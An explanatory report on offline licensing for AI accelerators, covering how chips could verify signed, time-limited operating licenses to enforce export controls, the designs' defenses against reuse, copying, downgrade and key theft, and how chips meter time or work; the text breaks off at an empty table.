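# Offline licensing and time-limited operating authorization for AI chips

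## What an operating license for a chip is and why it was proposed

An operating license is a signed digital message that permits one particular AI chip to run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's data center GPUs, are processors designed for the large parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. If a chip's license runs out and nobody has loaded a new one, the chip stops or slows to a small fraction of its normal speed. Researchers at American think tanks proposed such licenses in January 2024, mainly to enforce US export controls on chips that have already left the country. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip checks each license itself, without a live connection to the signer.

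Suppose, with invented figures, that an issuer (the regulator, manufacturer or group of parties that signs licenses) sends a chip a license for 168 hours of running every Monday. One Monday, the chip still has 48 hours left from earlier licenses. The data center's management software loads the new license, the chip checks the signature and serial number on it, and the allowance (the running time the chip may still use) rises to 216 hours. A counter then subtracts an hour for each hour of running. When the next license arrives the following Monday, 48 hours remain, and the people whose programs run on the chip notice nothing. Those 48 hours are the renewal margin, which gives the operator time to repair a broken link or follow up on a late license.

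Now suppose the issuer learns on Tuesday morning that someone has resold the chip to a buyer excluded by the export rules. The issuer sends the chip nothing and stops signing licenses for its serial number, which is called non-renewal. The chip has 192 hours left, so it keeps computing for eight more days, until Wednesday of the following week. This period is called the residual running time. When the allowance reaches zero, the license lapses, regardless of who holds the chip or where it is.

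### The security features underneath

Most of the components of an operating license existed before it was proposed. A license check can be part of a chip's firmware, the software stored on a device that starts it up and controls its basic functions. Manufacturers can update firmware after sale. The check can also be built into the chip's circuits, which are harder to alter, but engineers must design them years before the chip ships.

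Digital signatures make the license hard to forge. The issuer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. Signing software combines the private key with the text of the license to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the text. If someone changes even one digit of the license, such as 168 hours to 968, the check fails. The public key isn't secret, and a smuggler who reads it from the chip can't use it to forge a license. However, the chip must prevent anyone from replacing it with their own. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore specify in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the chip should store the public key in memory that no one can modify.

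One-time fuses provide such memory. They are microscopic links in the silicon that the manufacturer can blow but nobody can restore, so the pattern of blown and intact links permanently records a number. In secure boot, a small fixed program uses a key stored this way to check the firmware's signature each time the device powers on, and a device with unsigned firmware does not start. Offline licensing depends on secure boot because the holder could otherwise install firmware without the license check. O'Gara and colleagues describe the two as closely related, and the main difference is that a license carries a quantity that runs down, so the chip repeatedly needs a new signature.

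Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, drawing on earlier work at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU, already has keys fused in at manufacture and a secure boot process that verifies signed firmware. Licensing needs more than these features, because chip designers have mostly built them to protect the user's data and code against outsiders. Under a licensing scheme, the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as needed. O'Gara and colleagues argue that licensing therefore requires an unusually high standard of resistance to physical tampering.

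### Why the scheme relies on silence

An off command works only if it reaches the chip. Someone who holds a rack of smuggled accelerators also controls the building and the network connection, and can keep any command out by disconnecting the rack from the network or filtering its traffic. Some chips sit in air-gapped sites, whose computers have no outside network connection. A hidden radio receiver would be little better, since metal shielding blocks the signal and honest customers would rightly regard the receiver as a back door.

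A licensed chip stops working unless its holder can supply something that only the issuer can make, so disconnecting the chip from the network now works against a smuggler. Engineers call such a device a dead man's switch, after the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes if the driver collapses and lets go. Ansari applies the term to chips that halt when their authorization runs out.

Restricting a chip when its license runs out, rather than when it receives an off command, has drawbacks. A chip cannot tell whether a license is missing because the issuer refused it, a server crashed, or the manufacturer went bankrupt, and an honest customer's chips lapse just as a smuggler's do. The issuer must also keep signing licenses for every legitimate chip as long as it stays in service, whereas off commands would be needed only for the few chips that went astray. A smuggler with nothing to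 gain from blocking messages will instead attack the chip's counter, the memory that stores the count, or the mechanism that slows the chip down. O'Gara and colleagues list attacks on the meter and on the slowdown among the design's weak points.

Withholding licenses also works only if the issuer knows when to withhold them. A license is a small file that can be sent by any route, including an email from the original buyer. If that buyer secretly resells chips but keeps requesting licenses for them and forwarding those to the new owner, the chips keep running. The issuer therefore has to discover the resale some other way, or require evidence of each chip's location before renewing its license.

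### Operating licenses and export licenses

The word "license" causes some confusion because the same policy debate also uses it for a legal document. An export license is a government's permission to ship goods to a particular buyer, granted before the chip leaves and legally enforceable against people and companies. An operating license is digital, and the chip itself reads it and acts on it for as long as it runs. O'Gara and colleagues state that the digital license is unrelated to export approval.

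The US rules of late 2026 are an example of the legal kind. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that since 19 November, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced accelerators to any data center, anywhere, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying those chips. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. A lawsuit can cost a cloud provider a lot of money, but the GPUs keep running during the case.

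The two can be joined, though, and the proposal began with joining them.

### Where the idea came from

The founding text is *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published on 8 January 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Secure, Governable Chips* argues that export controls must be broad to be effective, but that broad controls damage American chip firms, push other countries to build supply chains without American parts, and alienate partners. They are also hard to enforce, and smuggling was already under way. If a regulator could act on a chip after its sale, the paper argues, export rules could be narrower and aimed at particular users.

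The plan would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required an operating license, the license was current. The license would help enforce a second tool, "verification", in which a chip's user proves a claim about a computation, such as its size, without revealing the data. Anyone who refused a legally required verification, or who had obtained the chip in violation of export terms, would receive no further licenses.

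The CNAS report proposed introducing operating licenses in stages, and did not claim that existing chips could hold out against a determined state. First, firmware updates would tie an early form of operating license to the terms of the export license for chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion (the movement of chips to users or countries that the export license does not allow). Next would come chips on which tampering leaves permanent marks, combined with occasional inspections, and finally tamper-proof hardware. The report estimated that the work would take the leading firms 18 months to four years. In return, it suggested that the Commerce Department promise access to export markets for chips with the right features. In December, CNAS (2024) proposed more specifically that the department define a set of features and exempt exported hardware that had them from new restrictions.

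RAND published its own study ten days after the January report. The subtitle of working paper WR-A3056-1, by Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors, gives its purpose as "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" otherwise covered by 3A090 and 4A090, the export control classifications under which the United States restricts advanced AI chips. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms that could limit what buyers do with American-designed chips, along with attacks on them and possible defenses. In Ansari's description, the "fixed set" allows fast connections only among a group of chips approved beforehand, so that a buyer cannot wire many small purchases into a large cluster. Under offline licensing, a GPU falls back to 1 percent of its computing performance when its license expires. Kulp and colleagues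 observed that the H100 already counts its operations and data transfers, and proposed extra logic to hold those counts below a maximum set by the license. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach and the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

James Petrie worked the idea out in detail in two designs. One places thousands of small license checks in the chip's circuits. The other is simpler and is described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). A firmware update could deliver it, perhaps within a year, to chips with suitable security features. Despite the paper's title, its abstract gives the purpose as preventing unregulated training of potentially dangerous AI models. O'Gara and colleagues, whose work grew out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning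 and policy, had a similarly broad aim. They wanted tools that governments could use to check and enforce rules on high-risk AI development, including agreements between states that do not trust one another, with export control as one use among several. They compared licenses to temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computation, and adopted the RAND paper's division into licenses, meters that track use, and throttling actions that cut performance when no valid license is present.

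O'Gara and colleagues were cautious about the bargain behind the CNAS proposal. They reasoned that if a regulator could reliably locate chips and deactivate them in prohibited countries, firms could keep selling to third countries that might otherwise face controls. But they doubted that governments would roll back existing controls on that basis, because the confidence required might be extremely high. Even proponents of licensing are thus unsure whether it would open any new market to chipmakers, which matters because the CNAS plan depends on those firms to pay for the engineering.

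Ansari's paper of April 2026 deals with a complaint about this whole literature: policy writers invoke "hardware kill switches" without asking whether anyone can build them. He sorted 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that prototypes or production systems exist; "near-term" means engineering without fundamental research; "requires R&D" means plausible, but with no working prototype; "speculative" means a concept with no clear path to a product. These are the ratings closest to licensing:

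| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Export controls on hardware | Currently deployable |
| Legal reporting duties for large training runs | Currently deployable |
| Software-based location checks | Near-term |
| Signed licenses built on existing chip security features | Near-term |
| Signed licenses that resist a state with physical access to the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the chip's own circuits | Requires R&D |
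| Remote disabling after diversion | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

Most of the apparent disagreement about readiness, shown in the two middle rows on signed licenses, arises because Petrie's "within a year" and Ansari's "requires R&D" refer to different opponents. A firmware check may well stop a reseller who wants no trouble but fail against a national laboratory. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, so they would not reflect unpublished work inside chip companies. He took the more conservative view wherever sources disagreed and tested no hardware. Remote disabling has a low political rating because of concerns about sovereignty. Ansari argues that many states will not accept accelerators that a foreign authority can shut down, and the proposals to divide that authority among several governments are still only outlines.

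### What exists at the end of 2026

No AI accelerator on the market is publicly known to need a renewed license from a regulator or manufacturer to keep running. Commercial products such as Intel On Demand impose a much narrower restriction, tying some chip features to a purchased license. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, a column for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, knew of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling deployed chips over an export violation. The column warns that the next generation of chips may contain a kill switch, but offers no evidence of a product that has one.

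Manufacturers have acted on location verification instead. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mostly rent out GPU capacity to AI developers, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Its stated aim is to combat "possible smuggling and diversion", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool lets operators show the identity and location of their GPUs when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security audits them, and TechPowerUp notes that it had largely been optional until then. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. Voltgrid News, a small trade outlet, reports in *NVIDIA Location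 Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location accuracy is about 20 miles at best.

Fleet Intelligence appears to lack the defining feature of an operating license, a way to halt the GPU. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source, read-only program that runs on the customer's servers and sends GPU readings to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also provides cryptographic proof that the components are genuine. If an operator removes the program, Nvidia can no longer monitor the hardware and may draw its own conclusions, but the chips keep working. TechRadar found that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement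 procedure or penalty for noncompliance. An issuer of operating licenses would need this kind of information about GPUs to decide whose licenses to renew.

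## How a chip checks a license, and how the design resists reuse, copying and old firmware

James Petrie's two designs describe in detail how a chip could check its own license. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes adding the check to existing chips through a firmware update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the circuits of future chips, with thousands of copies on each chip. Most parts of both designs are there to counter something a hostile owner might try.

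### From the license file to the halt

In the firmware design, a license is a small file containing a chip identifier, a license number, an allowance and a signature. Only the identified chip may use the license. The license number increases with each new license for that chip. The allowance is measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The issuer signs the three entries together, so moving an allowance from one license to another invalidates the signature.

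The sample license in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* grants 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), a typical speed for a recent data center GPU, a chip uses that up in about a week:

10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The paper's design counts cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track running time, which gives regulators a simple quantity to write rules about. The design is meant only to switch chips on or off, without finer control over what they compute.

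The firmware looks for a license after secure boot and again whenever the allowance runs out. It searches the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and accepts a license only if four things hold:

1. The chip's identity number matches the one in the license.
2. The license number is higher than any the chip has already accepted.
3. The allowance is a reasonable amount. A negative number, for example, fails.
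4. The signature fits both the contents of the license and the issuer's public key.

A genuine signature proves only that the issuer wrote the license. The first two checks are needed because the license may still belong to another chip, or this chip may have already used it. The check on the amount probably guards against the issuer's own mistakes, since nobody can alter an allowance once it is signed.

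When a license passes the checks, the firmware records its number as used, adds its cycles to the allowance and lets the chip compute normally. The allowance falls as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another license. If the firmware finds none, it reports an error and requests more licenses, and the chip does no computing until a valid one arrives.

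Ideally the chip would store several licenses, so that it could move from one to the next without stopping. The next license would stay in memory until the meter reached zero, whereas in the Monday renewals described earlier, a new license topped up an allowance that had not yet run out. Stored licenses count toward the residual running time, so a chip with a full allowance from the sample license and three more in memory could run for about 27 days after the issuer stopped signing.

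The firmware records a license as used before it adds the cycles. Otherwise, if the recording failed, the chip would be running on a license that it could accept again later. In this order, a failure can lose an honest customer one license, but it doesn't let a dishonest customer reuse one. *WADJET* (2026) applies the same rule to single computing jobs, using a gate for accelerators built on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The gate verifies a whole 96-byte job, checks that its sequence number is new and marks the number as used before passing the job to the accelerator, with the start command last.

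Petrie's design stores the issuer's public key in the firmware, where secure boot protects it from the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues specified a stricter arrangement, with the key in memory that no one can modify. The manufacturer can replace Petrie's key with an update, which helps an issuer that has to change keys but also makes the manufacturer's signing key as valuable to a thief as the issuer's.

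### Using a license twice

Someone who could load the same license every week could run the chip indefinitely. The check on the license number prevents this only if nobody can change the chip's record of the numbers it has accepted. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for that record because outside equipment can usually write to it. Signing the record stops crude edits, but the owner can still save a copy of the old record with its signature and restore it later.

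Cryptographic modules that compute on data split between parties have the same problem. According to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a counter file on the host computer does not protect them, because the host can restore an old copy. The paper requires a restarted module either to use a trusted counter that never goes down or to erase its old master key and start a new session. Petrie's two defenses against reuse are similar: a counter that only rises, and a random number that makes each request new.

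Chips that block old firmware already have a rising counter, made of one-time fuses, that records the lowest firmware version they will accept. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests using spare fuses in the same memory to record the licenses.

Counting licenses with fuses uses many bits, though. A blown fuse cannot be reset, so a fuse counter cannot count in ordinary binary, where going from 7 to 8 changes 0111 to 1000 and clears three bits. The simplest fuse counter instead blows one more fuse for each license and counts the blown ones, so the number of spare bits limits how many licenses the chip can use over its lifetime. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits, but could not tell from public documents how many the H100 has.

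With 100 spare bits and a service life of five years, the chip can accept 100 licenses in about 1,826 days, so each has to last at least 18 days. The same division gives the other rows:

| Spare fuse bits | Licenses per year, over five years | Shortest workable license |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 183 days |
| 50 | 10 | 37 days |
| 100 | 20 | 18 days |
| 268 | 54 | 6.8 days (the sample license) |
| 1,826 | 365 | 1 day |

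The paper's sample license therefore fits only a chip near the upper end of Petrie's guess. On a chip with 100 spare bits, each license would have to cover about 2.7 × 10^15 cycles, so a smuggler whose license had just started could keep using the chip for two and a half weeks after the issuer stopped renewing. With 10 spare bits, the smuggler could use it for half a year.

The firmware design discards whatever remains of a license when the chip loses power, because the owner could copy an allowance saved in ordinary memory and restore it later. Each restart therefore requires a new license and blows another fuse. On the 100-bit chip, 20 licenses a year have to cover maintenance shutdowns as well as expiries. Longer licenses use fewer fuses but lose more running time at each restart. A chip that loses power halfway through an 18-day license loses nine days.

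Because of the counter, licenses also need consecutive numbers, and the operator has to load them in order. If the issuer skipped from license 41 to license 45, the chip would blow four fuses for one license. If the operator loaded 42 before 41, the chip would never accept 41.

A chip without spare secure memory can use the other defense. At each start it generates a usage request containing a nonce, a random number used once, and the owner sends the request to the issuer, who signs and returns it. The chip then computes for a set number of operations before it needs a new authorization. An old answer does not match a new request, so the chip does not have to protect a record of past licenses or blow a fuse. This method requires more traffic, and every restart has to wait for a reply, because an issuer can sign numbered licenses months ahead but cannot sign a nonce that the chip has not yet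 generated.

A chip with a live link needs no random number generator. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that checks a chip's location by radio, through a base station at the approved site. The checks are numbered in sequence, and a chip that passes receives a short signed license bound to its identity and the check's number. Replaying a recorded reply fails because the number has since advanced. The scheme is not offline licensing, since compute stops soon after anyone cuts the radio link.

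### Thousands of separate checks

The firmware design has one meter, one check of the meter against the allowance, and one way of halting the chip. An attacker who disables any of these can run the chip without limit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* lists these attacks and suggests modest defenses. Redundant meters can catch a false reading, and the check can be built into an operation that happens often and is hard to switch off. For the halting mechanism, the paper says only that the defense depends on how engineers build it.

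The 2025 design places thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, among the chip's ordinary logic, and each one does its own license check. Each block also does a simple job that the chip needs, such as addition, or sending data packets left or right according to the first digit of their address. When a block's allowance is zero, it stops doing that job. Petrie argues that this design reverses attackers' usual advantage of needing to succeed only once, because an attacker has to get past most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic next to them, and then do it again on the next chip.

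A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and other circuits on the chip collect the nonces from all blocks and send them out, usually through the chip's owner.
3. The issuer signs a license for each nonce and sends the licenses back.
4. The block checks the signature against its own nonce and a public key wired into the circuit. If both fit, it raises its allowance by a set amount.
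5. Each authorized operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block's job stops.

The circuits that collect nonces and deliver licenses need little protection, because the check inside the block fails if someone tampers with a message on the way.

Signature checking takes up most of a block. Petrie chose ECDSA, a widely used signature method, and cited a published circuit that performs it with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which he rounded to 40,000 for the whole block. One published random number generator needs only 70 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block would use about half a millionth of them, and 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent.

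That percentage is a share of transistors, but Petrie treats it as a share of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip. His calculation leaves out the wiring that links the blocks to the rest of the chip. He acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the layout, and proposes putting them where signal timing is less tight.

The protection against reuse rests on the length of the nonce. An old license would work again only if a block happened to generate a nonce that the issuer had already signed. Petrie estimated the odds for a million chips that receive two licenses per block per day for five years. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the number of licenses ever signed is

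10,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 1,825 ≈ 3.65 × 10^13

There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible nonces. Dividing the number of earlier nonces by this number gives a chance of about 10^-25 that a new nonce matches one of them. (The footnote with this calculation gives 1,000 blocks per chip, but its total matches 10,000. Using 1,000 would make a match ten times less likely.) After a trillion new nonces, the chance of any match would be about one in ten trillion.

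These odds hold only if all 128 bits are unpredictable. If a faulty or biased generator produced only 64 unpredictable bits, the same calculation would give odds of about one in 500,000 for each new nonce, which is far too high if an opponent can keep requesting nonces. Petrie therefore proposed mixing several random sources within a block, and adding blocks of other kinds so that no single weakness unlocks the whole chip.

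One kind of block uses no random numbers. It combines a permanent block number with a license counter held in antifuses, which are links that start open and close permanently when programmed. Daily licenses over five years take about 2,000 antifuse bits, roughly the number in the last row of the fuse table, but here each block needs that many. If all 10,000 blocks worked this way, the chip would need 20 million. Programming an antifuse also takes a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which Petrie notes an attacker might disable.

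Another kind uses no cryptography. The issuer and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce picks 50 of them for the license to contain. Petrie allowed about 100 licenses in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 of the secret bits. A forger who had seen every license would know about half the bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25, which takes 2^25, or about 34 million, attempts. With a one-second delay built into each attempt, this takes about a year. The protection is much weaker than a signature's, but a breakthrough in code-breaking would not weaken it. Petrie had in mind quantum computers, which may one day break ECDSA.

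Each block needs its own nonce and license, so traffic grows with the number of blocks. The paper puts the nonces leaving a chip at about 10 kilobytes, which fits about 1,000 blocks at 16 bytes each. With 10,000 blocks, each renewal would send out 160 kilobytes, and the issuer would have to sign 10,000 licenses per chip. Petrie worried more about secrecy than volume, because a secure data center may object to regularly sending out data that looks random.

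### Copying a license to other chips

Without an identity check, one license could authorize thousands of chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* therefore requires every chip to have a unique identity number that is very hard to change. A chip that lacks one could generate a random number and store it in secure memory. The number does not have to be secret, and the owner must be able to read it because a license request has to identify the chip.

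The security blocks prevent copying without an identity number, because a license issued for one block's nonce does not work on any other block. However, a nonce is a random number and does not show which chip produced it. A dishonest customer could submit nonces from smuggled chips and claim that they came from registered ones, and the issuer would need other evidence to notice. Petrie leaves aside how the issuer decides whom to authorize. To prove where a nonce came from, each chip could sign its requests with its own private key, but his main design deliberately stores no secrets on the chip, so that an attacker who takes one apart has none to extract. A device key would reintroduce that risk, although a thief who extracted one could impersonate only that chip.

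A chip can be identified by its physical fingerprint instead of a stored identity. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and test programs can measure them. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes running such programs on every chip before sale and recording the results. After sale, trusted servers would periodically have the chip rerun the tests and compare the results with the record. The response time would also give an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The paper proposes this for checking location, but an issuer could in principle require the same proof before each license renewal. Chips without a network connection could not respond to the timed requests.

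### Going back to older firmware

Chips sold before a licensing scheme starts would have genuine firmware with no license check. Secure boot would still accept that firmware after an update, because the manufacturer signed it. The fuse counter guards against this by recording the lowest version the chip will accept. Engineers call it a ratchet because it moves in only one direction. Once it has passed the last version without licensing, the chip cannot start on that version again.

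The factory can set the ratchet on new chips. For chips already in use, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes that the owner install the licensing firmware and raise the ratchet at the same time. The manufacturer can then verify this through device attestation. The chip signs a report on its state with its private key, and the manufacturer checks the signature against the public key it holds for that chip. The paper proposes adding the ratchet's value to attestation reports if they don't already include it.

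Owners need a reason to install the update. The paper suggests legal compulsion where possible, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment on future export applications. These incentives work on a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but they have little effect on someone who bought smuggled GPUs and has no warranty.

Mistakes in the licensing firmware are harder to deal with. A flawed signed release remains usable on every chip whose ratchet has not moved past it, so it can permanently defeat licensing on those chips. An issuer could withhold licenses from chips that report an outdated version, but this does not help if the flaw lets a chip run without a license. The paper recommends testing each release thoroughly and rewarding researchers who report flaws privately.

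The circuit design avoids the downgrade problem because nobody can reinstall an earlier version of a circuit. But nobody can repair a circuit after manufacture either, so a flaw in a security block is permanent, and it could as easily stop honest customers as let unauthorized users through. Petrie expects chipmakers to limit the risk to honest customers with the methods they already use on other circuit blocks.

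### Saving licenses for later

The license in the firmware design contains no date. A customer who requests a license for one week of running every week, but runs the chips half the time, would have about 26 weeks of unused licenses after a year, and these would still work if the issuer stopped signing new ones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that the issuer require attestation that a chip has used up its earlier licenses before sending more. The issuer can still allow a small reserve, which honest operators need to avoid interruptions. A larger reserve is more convenient for them but slows a shutdown.

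Under the 2025 design, a customer cannot save license files for later, because each works only with the nonce a block is currently using. Allowance could still build up, because a block adds each new license to what it already has and Petrie describes no ceiling. The issuer would therefore need to limit how often it signs for a given chip. Any accumulated allowance is lost when the power goes off, and a chip cannot be shipped abroad while running. A smuggled chip of this design would arrive with no allowance and need an issuer's signature before it did any work, whereas a chip with Petrie's firmware could arrive with unused licenses in its memory.

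### Theft of the signing key

The defenses against reuse, copying and hoarding all depend on only the issuer being able to sign licenses. Someone with a copy of the issuer's private key could write unlimited licenses for any chip that trusts the matching public key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of an approved group, such as two out of three. With a two-out-of-three rule, a thief has to steal keys from two separate organizations, and the chips keep receiving licenses if one organization loses its key or refuses to sign. Any two of the three could also stop the chips by withholding their signatures. The paper therefore treats the choice of signers as both a political and a technical question.

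Petrie later added separate keys for different batches of chips and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. With ten equal batches, one stolen key can unlock only a tenth of the chips. Backup copies protect against losing the keys, which would leave nobody able to sign licenses.

He also wants the public key fixed in the pattern of the circuit, so that nobody can load a wrong one after manufacture. Giving each batch its own key would then require changing at least one of the expensive masks that print the circuit. Writing the key into antifuses at the factory would make batch keys cheap, but he rejected this option as more open to error and sabotage. He does not estimate the cost of either method.

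Recovery from a key theft also differs between the designs. With firmware, the manufacturer can release a version that trusts a new public key and tell owners to raise the ratchet. Honest owners would install it, but the owners the regulator worries about would keep their chips on the old version, which accepts forged licenses. Circuits with a fixed key cannot be changed, so the stolen key would work on that batch for the life of the chips.

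The firmware design has a second key to protect, the manufacturer's signing key. Anyone who obtains it can sign modified firmware with the license check removed, and a dishonest employee could do the same. With the circuit design, the corresponding risk is that someone secretly alters the chip during design or manufacture. Petrie proposes auditing the final layout, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with it.

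### What the designs take for granted

Neither paper reports a chip, or even a test program, that performs these checks. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but adds that accurate estimates would need details that manufacturers do not publish. Its case for using existing hardware relies on a product brief in which Nvidia states that the H100 has secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. The paper infers from this that the chip has the kind of secure memory that licenses require. That inference is reasonable, but whether licenses could last a week or half a year depends on how much of that memory is free.

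The numbers for the security blocks come from adding up the sizes of published components, and a smaller experiment supports part of the estimate. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, 2026), describes a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when it receives an authenticated 64-byte message. Forzani added the circuit to two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests on the circuit description rather than a manufactured chip, it accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. The check took about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a microsecond at the speed of a data center GPU. Forzani estimated that the module would take up less than one millionth of a GPU's die area, the same order of size as one of Petrie's blocks. The thesis covers only an off command and a single module. The module uses a secret key stored on the chip,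 so the tests did not cover the public-key check that makes up most of a security block. Nobody has shown that a working accelerator can hold 10,000 blocks without slowing down. Ansari cites an assessment that rates on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because they lack functional prototypes.

False alarms are another open problem, because the firmware design treats disagreement between redundant meters as tampering and discards the rest of the license. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated a harsher rule, under which a single failed radio check permanently erased the chip's key. The time limit for each check rejected about one honest reply in a thousand. Within 1,000 checks, the rule had locked 9 of 20 honest chips on ordinary 5G and 11 of 20 on a faster configuration. Chance alone predicts a similar result, since a one-in-a-thousand error has a 63 percent chance of occurring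 at least once in 1,000 tries. When they replayed the same timings with short licenses instead of erasure, no honest chip stopped for longer than one check. Losing part of one license is much milder than losing the key, but each false alarm still uses up a fuse, which matters on a chip with few spares.

How much these gaps matter depends on the opponent. The CNAS report of January 2024 distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Petrie's firmware version best suits the least adversarial of these. He accepts that physical attacks on single chips will succeed, and relies on their being costly and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. He designed the 2025 version against a covert project with a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise, trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He lists a state that attacks openly as the more ambitious case, and concedes that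 a state may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Whoever the opponent, a leading chipmaker would first have to adopt the block design, and chips containing it would then take several years to replace those already installed.

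## Measuring time or use on a chip that has no network connection

A license grants a fixed amount of time or use, and the chip has to measure how much is left. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues, following the RAND study, list alternatives including clock time, hours switched on, energy drawn, arithmetic operations, and data moved to and from memory. Most proposals use calendar time, clock cycles or work done.

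| The license counts | What the chip must measure | What the owner could distort | What renewal requests show the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | The current date | Stop the clock or set it back | That someone still wants the chip to run |
| Clock cycles | Ticks of the clock that drives the computation | Slow the meter's clock but not the computation | Roughly how long the chip ran |
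| Work done | Operations, or bytes moved | Reset the counter, or move work to circuits it doesn't cover | How much the chip computed, and perhaps what kind of program it ran |

### Dates, cycles and operations

A license valid until 31 March expires that day whether the chip was busy or idle. Unused licenses also expire in storage, which solves the hoarding problem. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest a deadline for loading a license. But a date doesn't limit how much the chip computes, and the chip must be able to determine the current date.

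A meter that counts clock cycles doesn't need to know the date. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* also notes that a chip probably has several hardware clocks, so firmware can compare them to detect tampering.

Many regulators care about the size of a training run, and counting a chip's operations comes closest to measuring it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set a quota of arithmetic operations for each chip. A hypothetical chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would perform about 6 × 10^20 in a week. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take about 165,000 such chips a week, so an issuer could keep 10,000 of them below the combined threshold by licensing each for less than 16.5 weeks of work. The issuer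 would have to add up the licenses itself, since each chip counts only its own operations.

Deciding what counts as an operation is difficult. O'Gara and colleagues associate floating-point units, which handle fractional numbers, with high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and integer units with a faster kind. A meter on the floating-point units alone would miss a program rewritten to use integers. Meters could also measure memory traffic, which reflects the movement of model weights and training data, or traffic between chips, which reflects work spread across a cluster. Using several meters makes evasion harder but reveals more about the customer's program. O'Gara and colleagues warn that reports on chip use could expose trade secrets or military activity, and that fear of leaks might push developers to race harder.

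The performance counters already on AI chips are unsuitable for metering licensed use because the user can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues call for secure meters that reset only under approved conditions, such as a license renewal.

Petrie's security blocks also count work, but different blocks do different jobs. During a large matrix multiplication, a block that adds numbers might use up its allowance much faster than one that routes data, and the chip would start producing faulty results when the first blocks ran out. The issuer would have to make each license large enough for the busiest blocks.

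### Slowing the clock

An owner can make a cycle-based license last longer by running the chip more slowly. If the license grants N cycles and the clock runs at f cycles per second, the license lasts N ÷ f seconds. If the chip performs at most w operations per cycle, the license allows at most N × w operations, whatever the clock speed.

Here is Petrie's sample license of 10^15 cycles on an invented chip that performs up to 600,000 operations per cycle:

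| Clock speed | License lasts | Operations per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
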